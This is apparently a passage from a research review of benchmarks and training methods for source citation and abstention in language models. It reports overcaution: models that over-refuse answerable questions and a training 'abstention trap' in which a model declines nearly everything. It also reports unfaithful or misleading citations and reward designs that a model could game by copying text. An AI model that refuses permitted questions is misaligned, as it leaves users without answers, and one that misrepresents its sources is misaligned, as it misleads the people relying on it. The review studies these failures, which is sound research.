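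A model can also get a low rate by knowing very little and declining nearly always. In early September 2026, the model with the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score at *L* = 1. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always declines, and so scores 0, would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, when the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The best scores are now around 50, though on different questions, so constant refusal no longer looks competitive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models and the absence of hallucination a separate 5%, so a program that never answered would still earn a third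 of the credit available for this test.

AA-Omniscience is only indirectly relevant to the sourcing rule. It gives the model no documents to cite, so a model that followed the rule would decline every question. The test is most useful for choosing a model that will decline to answer when a search finds nothing.

### Damaging the documents

An evaluator can test this directly by taking documents that answer a question and altering them so that they no longer do. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), presented at the EACL conference on computational linguistics, takes this approach. It uses 176 written instructions, in six categories, for altering a question or its documents.

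| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another |
| Missing information | The name of the chief executive is gone |
| False premise | The question concerns a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two people's salaries |
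| Opinion from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives their dimensions |

Each category has three levels of damage. The model should answer at the lowest level, where a competent reader can still work out the answer, and decline at the other two. Including the lowest level was a good decision because it prevents a model from doing well by declining whenever something looks odd.

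Language models altered the questions, and an altered question entered the test only if every model in a panel approved it. One set has 1,600 questions with short answers, and the other has 1,506 questions that each come with several documents. An expert checked 180 questions from each set and accepted 93% of the short-answer sample and 88% of the multi-document sample. Perhaps 12% of the multi-document questions are therefore faulty, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

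Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the short-answer set, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on the multi-document set, where DeepSeek-R1 was highest at 47.4%. These figures understate how often models hold back when they should, because a refusal counts as accurate only if the model also names the right reason. When revenue figures contradict each other, for example, a model that declines to answer but reports that information is missing gets no credit. That error matters because the user might go looking for a document that was already there, but the model has not misled anyone about the revenue.

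Muhamed and colleagues found that deciding when to decline and knowing why are separate skills. On the short-answer set, GPT-4o failed to decline when it should have only 4.3% of the time, but it picked the right reason in just 54.1% of cases. It also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. These were lightly damaged versions of questions it had answered correctly, so the figure measures how readily slight damage makes it decline, not how often it over-refuses in ordinary use. Across models, fewer missed refusals tended to go with more false ones, with a correlation of −0.78. Several models may have been at different points on much the same risk-coverage curve, differing little in how well they could tell good documents from bad.

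When given several documents, models much more often failed to decline questions they should have declined, while their rate of wrong answers to answerable questions stayed below 3.4%. This is a concern for law and medicine, where a system normally retrieves several documents at once. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gains on AA-Omniscience since then suggest that at least some newer models would do better.

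### Questions that have no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 collections, including questions that have no known answer, leave out a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, or call for up-to-date information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

They found, surprisingly, that training models to reason through a problem at length before answering made abstention worse by 24% on average. This was true even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had focused on. A likely explanation is that such training mostly uses solvable problems and rewards finding the solution, so a model gets no practice in concluding that there isn't one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation to some extent, reporting that reasoning models register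 internally that a problem can't be solved and then fail to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between internal signals and behaviour in open models.

Letting a model reason for longer is different from training it to reason. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens (word fragments) for thinking, its refusal accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Gemini 4 Argon achieved its 4% hallucination rate with reasoning set to high. The tasks differ, so these findings don't overturn the 2025 result, but they make it hard to believe that reasoning is incompatible with restraint.

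In May 2026 Pan and colleagues published newer results on AbstentionBench. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models on just 656 questions and compared them with three far larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On questions with no known answer, their method had a higher abstention F1 than all three. The commercial models were still more accurate on questions that depended on recent facts. So a small model can learn to recognise some kinds of unanswerable question without knowing much about the world. In September 2026 Luo and colleagues still described abstention as poor, but they relied on AbstentionBench itself and the survey by Wen and colleagues, not on tests of the latest models.

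### Errors in the measuring

In most of these tests, a language model grades the answers. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with people 82.3% of the time. If its mistakes were evenly spread, a model that declined every unanswerable question would appear to decline 82% of them, and one that declined 90% would appear to decline 76%, shrinking the gap from ten points to six. Pan and colleagues' method beat a simpler version of itself on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is close to a tie given a single training run and a judge of this quality. They also used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assign rewards during training and to grade the final test, so some of the improvement could come from learning to produce phrases that this judge recognises as abstaining.

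Models acting as judges may also favour their own work. On the short-answer part of RefusalBench, models approved 91.0% of the altered questions they had written themselves and 82.1% of those written by other models. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, approving 75.7% of its own and 97.3% of the others. Some pairs of judges agreed barely more often than chance. Muhamed and colleagues required a unanimous vote, which protected the test from any one judge's leniency but not from blind spots that all the judges share. This is less of a problem for questions with short, exact answers, which is a point in favour of AA-Omniscience.

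Models can also do well on a test because its questions were in their training data. Muhamed and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. For a fixed set of *n* questions, they show that the chance of the measured score being off by more than *ε* is at most

2 exp(−2*n*(*ε* − Δ)²),

where Δ is how far memorisation and similar changes have shifted the score. The formula holds while Δ is smaller than *ε*. After that it guarantees nothing, however many questions the test has. If an evaluator writes *m* fresh questions for each round, Δ disappears, and the limit for one round is 2 exp(−2*mε*²). For 1,600 questions and a margin of five points, that is less than 0.1%.

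The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but the 1,600 in RefusalBench are all variations on 100 originals. With 100 independent questions, the limit would be above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The true margin lies somewhere between those for 100 and 1,600 independent questions. The researchers acknowledge that developers could also train models on the 176 kinds of damage. New questions with those kinds of damage wouldn't reveal such training.

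Memorisation is not always a problem in practice. When Artificial Analysis launched its revised test in October 2026, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the two sets ranked the models almost identically, and that the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, when it should have been higher if models had learned the answers. The firm uses only private questions for the part of its main ranking that comes from this test, which is still sensible because public questions can be included in the next round of training.

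Search errors also distort the results. Suppose that a legal database contains the governing case, the search misses it, and the model declines. The model was right to decline given the documents it had, but an evaluator who labelled the question as answerable because the answer is in the database will count this as over-refusal. The developer may then make things worse by training the model to decline less often. Song and colleagues avoid this mistake by labelling each question according to the documents the model received, and RefusalBench avoids it by supplying the documents.

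Both therefore leave out the quality of the search. A system could do well on Trust-Score while declining most of what lawyers ask it, if its search engine is poor but its model correctly declines when the search results don't contain an answer. To find the fault, a law firm would have to label every question twice, for whether the database contains the answer and whether the search returned it. If the answer is in the database but the search didn't return it, the search needs fixing, not the model.

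## How are models trained to cite sources for their claims?

DeepMind's GopherCite had most of the parts that later citation training uses. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Google's LaMDA, from about the same time, gave only a link, so the user still had to find the relevant passage.

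### GopherCite, step by step

GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to the model. The model then writes its answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page as a single string, with special punctuation between the parts. When asked a question about Scooby-Doo, for example, it answered "A Great Dane dog", cited the page "Scooby-Doo", and quoted a sentence that mentions the characters' talking Great Dane. Because the output is a single string, an ordinary language model can do the whole task.

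Models can misquote, so GopherCite uses constrained decoding. Once the model opens a quotation, a program blocks every word fragment that would not continue an exact passage from the page. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the answer. Before any citation training, Gopher with this constraint gave good, supported answers to only 21% of a set of questions that call for explanations. The figure was 42% when Gopher wrote just the answer and a program then looked for the most similar sentences in the search results.

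To get training examples, the researchers showed Gopher a few cited answers, had it write tens of thousands more, and paid people to rate them. An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet either criterion without meeting the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. Its answer was supported, because the page it quoted makes that claim, but raters marked it implausible because it didn't explain why.

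The researchers briefly trained Gopher on about 5,000 answers that had passed both tests, mostly to teach it the format. Raters also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller model that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train GopherCite to write answers that the reward model scored more highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier version.

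After training, GopherCite can also write many answers to the same question, use the reward model to score them, and show the user the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, for short factual questions from Natural Questions and explanatory questions from ELI5, a collection from Reddit.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
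| Supervised training, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 75% | 67% |

Picking the best of many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. The top score on Natural Questions was 80%, close to the 84% for human-written reference answers. But the two tests covered only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

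### Declining by reward score

The GopherCite model always tries to answer. To make the system decline, Menick and colleagues set a threshold on the reward score. If the best answer scores below it, the system outputs "I don't know" instead. This is selective prediction with the reward score as the measure of confidence, and it worked better than using the probability the model gave to its own answer. When the system declined a little under a third of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5.

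Based on those figures, the threshold would take the system from roughly 80 good answers and 20 bad ones per 100 Natural Questions to 63 good and 7 bad. It loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On ELI5 it loses 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, which is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 0.6 times the benefit. An operator can move the threshold without retraining the model. Later methods train the model to decline, using questions that its documents can't answer.

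### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can cite sources as it writes, or finish a draft and then look for a source for each claim. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind. Human evaluators found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of responses when the system added citations afterwards, and in 69% when it cited while writing. The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On one set of claims, citing while writing had an F1 score of 94% but found only 27% of the reference citations.

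The methods also differed in ways other than timing, so the study doesn't establish that citing afterwards is better in itself. Its clearest finding is that retrieving documents improved citations more than anything else. On the same set of claims, giving a model retrieved documents raised the score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses. This partly suits the sourcing rule, because the system can delete any claim that the second search finds no source for. But *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* points out that the model cannot have based its answer on a source found afterwards.

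### Training without human raters

Human ratings are expensive, and later researchers have mostly replaced them with automatic checks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, gave GPT-4 related Wikipedia passages and had it write questions and cited answers. They kept an answer only if its citations scored an F1 of at least 0.9 from an entailment model, which left 13,225 of 31,823 examples. They then mixed in irrelevant passages to imitate a real search. They trained a model on these examples with supervised learning, then trained it to prefer the better answer in each of a set of pairs. They made the worse answers by adding, removing or swapping citations at random, or by having a model answer from irrelevant passages.

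This training raised the citation recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 2% to 83% on the ASQA questions, compared with 73% for GPT-4. But Llama's answers contained only about a third of the reference facts, while GPT-4's contained 41%. Llama's citation score may be inflated, because the researchers filtered the training examples with the same measure that the benchmark uses.

Reinforcement learning can reward each statement separately. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes eight responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A statement that contains a reference answer earns 0.5. It gains another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong, so a right answer with a wrong citation scores 0. Any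 statement without a reference answer also scores 0, whatever it cites, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage the model from adding invented detail to a well-sourced answer.

This stage, together with a second that taught the model when to decline, raised Qwen3-8B's citation F1 on ASQA from 75% to 88%. But when the smaller Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first, the training cut its score for correct answers from 63% to 51%.

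Long research reports have no single reference answer to check against, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search the web and write marking criteria for each question. The language model added new criteria during training, based on the strengths and weaknesses of the responses. A separate reward covered citations. A model can raise its citation precision just by copying what it retrieved, so the criteria can change to penalise copying. The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 88 on a test of summarising scientific literature, compared with 72 before reinforcement learning and 80 for OpenAI's Deep Research.

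The details of such rewards matter, because training pushes a model towards whatever they measure. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a similar research agent, with the citation reward

*R* = 0.6 × *F*1 + 0.4 × *S*,

where *F*1 measures how well the citations support the claims and *S* measures only their structure. A report with perfectly structured citations that supported nothing could still earn 0.4. The instructions for the model that judges support also describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the source text, which favours copying. Yet they require the source to support only "most information" in the statement, so a sentence with the right drug and the wrong dose might pass.

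### How well current systems cite

Commercial research agents now search dozens of times and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a pool of 130. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

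The test was strict because the evaluators counted uncertain cases as failures and, when a citation came at the end of a passage, checked every uncited sentence before it against the cited page, including sentences the model may not have meant to source. Other tests have given better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, and results vary too much between tests for any single figure to describe how well such systems cite.

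When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. They suspect that models are more likely to confuse sources when they have more of them to combine. If so, a developer can't satisfy the sourcing rule just by letting a model search for longer.

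Sometimes the evidence exists but the citation is missing or in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims in chatbots' answers had support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a search result the chatbot never cited. A second pass over the answer could repair these citations. Citations to the wrong paper are harder to fix. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical research questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The judge assessing support read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some support in the full papers.

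### Supported but false

Even a model trained to cite perfectly would make some claims that are supported but false, such as the one based on *Casey*. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative, so at least 37% were supported but untrue. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, it answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

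GopherCite was less truthful than the original Gopher, which had no sources and gave truthful answers 31% of the time. One reason is that Gopher was more likely to give an uninformative reply. Another is that a system that must quote a source is at a disadvantage when the truth is too obvious for anyone to write down. For example, few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Negative claims are also hard to source. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model might have to cite the career of every president.

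TruthfulQA is a deliberately hard test, so these figures don't mean that most cited answers are false. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that, in ordinary use, claims supported by a web page were more factual on average than claims without that support.

But the training does little to discourage misleading quotations. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it could not penalise a quotation that left out an important qualification. A medical model trained this way could quote one favourable trial and omit several that failed to repeat the result. Menick and colleagues suggest using a second model to search for evidence against each claim.

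### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make that statement. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees. The result looks the same as an answer taken from the page. GopherCite writes its quotation after its answer, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to ensure faithfulness.

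*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* also introduced the planting test that Khan and Bhuyan later reused. Command R+, a model built for cited answers, cited the document with the planted words in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The last figure means little without a control. When Khan and Bhuyan ran a control on a smaller model, it cited such documents again whether or not they contained planted words.

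Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and the study would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points. But planting has a weakness as a test. The altered document does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could just be following an instruction to answer from the documents.

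Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answered from retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model that gave the false number must have used the passages, and one that repeated the original must have answered from memory. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for a tiny Qwen model to 13.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they had used the passages.

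These rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it was moved by 120 to 200, and a model may be right to discount a page that puts a recent event in the nineteenth century. In a third of the cases that Abbas and colleagues could classify, the same model gave both the date in the passage and the date from its training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong, which might be the most useful response for a lawyer or doctor.

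Given one answer from memory and one that was not, entailment models ranked them correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is true when the page agrees with the model's memory, but in this experiment the cited passage no longer contained the date in the answer. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result also shows that these checkers are bad at spotting a wrong date.

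The process that determines whether a model cites a source may be partly separate from the one that determines its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it was given a relevant document and when it was given an irrelevant one. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about that country's capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. The study tested only one small model on simple questions, but reliance on matching names would help explain why a few planted words can change what a model cites.

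Unfaithful citations do the most harm when the documents have changed but the model still remembers the old version. For example, a law firm that updates its database after a ruling is overturned needs the model to follow the new text. Abbas and colleagues altered passages in their experiment, so a model that answered from memory cited a passage that contradicted its answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could state 220 facts without any documents, and it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

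Researchers have proposed ways to train for faithfulness directly. SelfCite, from 2025, rewards a citation if removing the cited text makes the model less likely to make the claim. Abbas and colleagues calculated this kind of drop in likelihood for their own examples, and it separated answers from memory and answers from documents only 59% of the time on average, perhaps because the model could still get the fact from another passage or from memory. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them, but they have not yet trained a model that way.

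## How are models trained to decline when the sources are not enough?

A model trained only to cite sources tends to cite something even when its documents don't contain the answer. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with FRONT, a 2024 method for teaching models to cite more precisely. The trained model answered 99% of the questions in ASQA, although the retrieved documents contained answers to only 64% of them. To learn when to decline, a model needs training examples in which declining is the right response.

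### Learning from pairs of responses

Trust-Align, the training method that Song and colleagues published alongside Trust-Score, supplies such examples. They began with about 10,000 questions from ASQA and two similar collections, favouring questions that are hard to answer without looking something up. For each question they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together covered the reference answer as well as all 100 did. They combined relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways to make about 70,000 pairings of a question with a set of documents. In the unanswerable pairings, the documents resemble ones that contain the answer, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that they are off topic.

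Each training example also needs a preferred response and a rejected one. When the documents were sufficient, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response by joining the reference facts to their citations. When they weren't, it was a standard apology for not finding an answer. To get rejected responses with realistic mistakes, Song and colleagues trained a small model, ran it on all the pairings and collected about 41,000 flawed responses. These contained five types of error, and one response could have several.

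| Error | Responses |
|---|---|
| Misses facts in the reference answer | 14,783 |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 13,067 |
| Adds redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Cites documents that don't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Declines an answerable question | 8,786 |

They kept roughly the worst half, which left 19,000 pairs for training.

The training itself uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model of the kind GopherCite had. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, DPO calculates a margin:

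*m* = *β* [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]

Here π is the model's probability for a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, and *β* is a constant. The margin starts at 0. If a refusal becomes twice as likely and the unwarranted answer half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4, about 1.4. Training minimises −log σ(*m*), where σ converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1. This pushes the margin up, but with less force as the margin grows.

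After Trust-Align, Llama 3 8B answered 56% of the ASQA questions, much closer to the 64% that were answerable. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable examples from the training data and retrained the model, it answered every question, its Trust-Score fell from 69% to 59%, and its citations got worse.

An answer rate near 64% doesn't show whether the model answered the right questions, but the published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions fell into each category.

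| ASQA questions | FRONT | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered | 609 | 416 |
| Answerable, declined | 1 | 194 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 330 | 119 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 8 | 219 |

Trust-Align prevented 211 unwarranted answers but also 193 warranted ones. That is a net benefit if an unwarranted answer does about as much harm as a warranted one does good, which seems a safe assumption in law or medicine. The model had also learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones to some extent, since it removed a larger share of the unwarranted answers, and declining at random would have removed equal shares of both. But it still declined 32% of the answerable questions and answered 35% of the unanswerable ones.

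### A reward with three values

Trust-Align's rejected responses came from another model and stayed the same throughout training. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses that the model has just written, so it can correct the mistakes the model currently makes. How readily the model learns to decline then depends largely on the score for declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule with *L* = 1, under which answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

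Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same question and compares them with each other. The advantage of a response is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the question is how long Nelson's prison term is, and the documents don't include the answer. The model writes four responses, three that invent a prison term and one that declines to answer. A common two-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

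| Response | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Each invented sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

All four responses score the same under the two-valued reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward trains it to decline more often and invent fewer claims.

Under the three-valued reward, a group's mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. Declining therefore has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, even if one of four responses is a lucky guess. Wei and colleagues say that the reward discourages declining in any group that contains a right answer, which isn't quite what the formula implies.

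They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions paired with retrieved web pages, and also tried other rewards for declining. The last two columns give the net score when an error subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and when it subtracts three times as much.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5 | −82 |
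| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 21 | −58 |
| −0.5 for declining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| +0.5 for declining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

After training with the three-valued reward, which gives 0 for declining, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers as before and more right ones. Compared with the model trained with the two-valued reward, it gave 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost fewer than 4 right ones. The two models differed most on questions that almost every method got wrong. On those, the first model declined 84.5% of the time, while the second gave a wrong answer nearly every time.

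Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining, but their measure of success sets *L* at 1. A reward of 0.5 raises the break-even point to 75%, which is the right threshold when *L* is 3, and the version trained with that reward did score best at *L* = 3. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that wanted *L* = 9 would need a reward of 0.8. None of the versions in the table is close to suitable for *L* = 9, since even with a reward of 0.5, about 24% of the answers the model gave were wrong.

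This reward doesn't teach the sourcing rule either. A right answer earns the full point whether the model found it in the documents or remembered it, so the model learns to decline when it is likely to be wrong rather than when it has no source.

### The abstention trap

A model can also learn to decline too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the three-valued reward sometimes made a model decline nearly everything early in training. The model gets many questions wrong at that stage, so many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups declining has a positive advantage. The model therefore declines more often, including on questions it would sometimes have got right, and has fewer chances to discover and strengthen right answers. Eventually all the responses in a group are refusals that earn the same reward, so the advantages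 are all 0 and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". It was worst with small batches of 64 questions, where the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

Their remedy, KARL, changes the reward according to whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, so right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

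That alone would still reward many early refusals, so KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, groups containing only wrong answers and refusals have no effect on training, which gives the model time to get better at answering. In the second stage, all the questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into refusals. When Gao and colleagues used the simpler reward for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped declining altogether and never recovered, because it no longer produced any refusals for the second stage to reward.

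They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, without retrieved documents, and also tested it on biomedical questions from BioASQ.

| | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined | BioASQ: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

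KARL got rid of most of the errors without losing right answers, whereas the three-valued reward lost some. Gao and colleagues therefore rate KARL higher on both sets. But their rating penalises errors by a fixed formula that can't be adjusted to the stakes, and KARL makes more errors than the three-valued reward. On Natural Questions, KARL gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100, so the three-valued reward is better once *L* is above 1.5. On BioASQ the threshold is 3.4. Caution that looks excessive in a general chatbot could be about right for one that gives drug doses.

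The extra errors come partly from how KARL decides which questions the model can answer. If the model writes eight responses and one happens to be right, KARL penalises it for declining. A doctor would surely prefer the model to decline such a question. A developer could keep the two stages, which deal with the trap, but require many more right answers in a group of responses before penalising refusals.

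### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, make the decision to decline depend on the documents. They chose passages in five ways, from ordinary keyword search to random selection, so that the irrelevant ones ranged from obviously useless to very misleading. They made sure the supporting passage was present in half of the training examples and replaced it with a distracting one in the other half.

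The model must begin its response either by quoting the evidence, and then answering, or by indicating that the evidence is insufficient, after which it may offer a best guess from knowledge stored in its parameters. It earns reward in steps, and a mistake at one step prevents it from earning the reward for later steps.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, but misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
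| Correctly indicates that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus credit for the quotation and answer |

In GRACE, a right answer from memory that the model presents as sourced earns a reward of only 0.5 if the documents don't support it. This is much closer to the sourcing rule than the rewards in TruthRL and KARL. But GRACE's "abstention" is a warning, since a guess may follow it. The reward doesn't depend on the guess, so training neither improves it nor stops the model from making it. A developer who wanted strict withholding could hide whatever came after the warning.

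Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on about 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and about 2,600 QASPER questions about scientific papers. On QASPER, the model gave the warning on 75% of unanswerable questions, up from 42% before training, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA, warnings on unanswerable questions rose only from 61% to 66%. The untrained model's prompt included three worked examples, one of them a refusal, which evidently taught it much of what it needed for HotpotQA. Zhao and colleagues ran each version once, so small differences may be due to chance.

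The same model was also trained with ARENA, an earlier method whose reward ignores missing evidence and so doesn't teach a model to detect it. The resulting model was about as accurate as GRACE on answerable questions but declined only 21% of the unanswerable ones on QASPER and 39% on HotpotQA.

The misleading passages in the training data also helped the model quote the right evidence. In a simpler version of the data, answerable questions came with only the supporting passages and unanswerable ones with arbitrary distractors. The resulting model was nearly as accurate, but its quotations scored 45% instead of 70% for overlap with the true evidence. Its training had never required it to find the right sentence among similar ones. But GRACE requires someone to mark the key evidence for every training question, which would be expensive for court judgments or patient records.

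### Learning to say what is missing

If a model only refuses, the user has to work out what to do next. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline and also name the missing information. One of their examples asks for the value of *x*² + *y* and gives an equation for *x*, but never defines *y*. A useful response declines and points out that *y* is undefined, because giving a different reason would lead the user to fix the wrong thing.

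The model was first trained on about 4,600 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems, roughly 30% of which were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Declines with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
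| Declines without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A small judging model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. On the paper's own test, training raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 9% to 68%, and the share it explained correctly from less than 1% to 55%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52% and explained 47% correctly.

Liang and colleagues report that the model still did well on answerable questions after training that included unanswerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, though it wrongly declined 20% of them. When they left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy reached 67.5% and the model almost never declined a question it should have answered. Learning to abstain therefore reduced the accuracy gain by about ten points.

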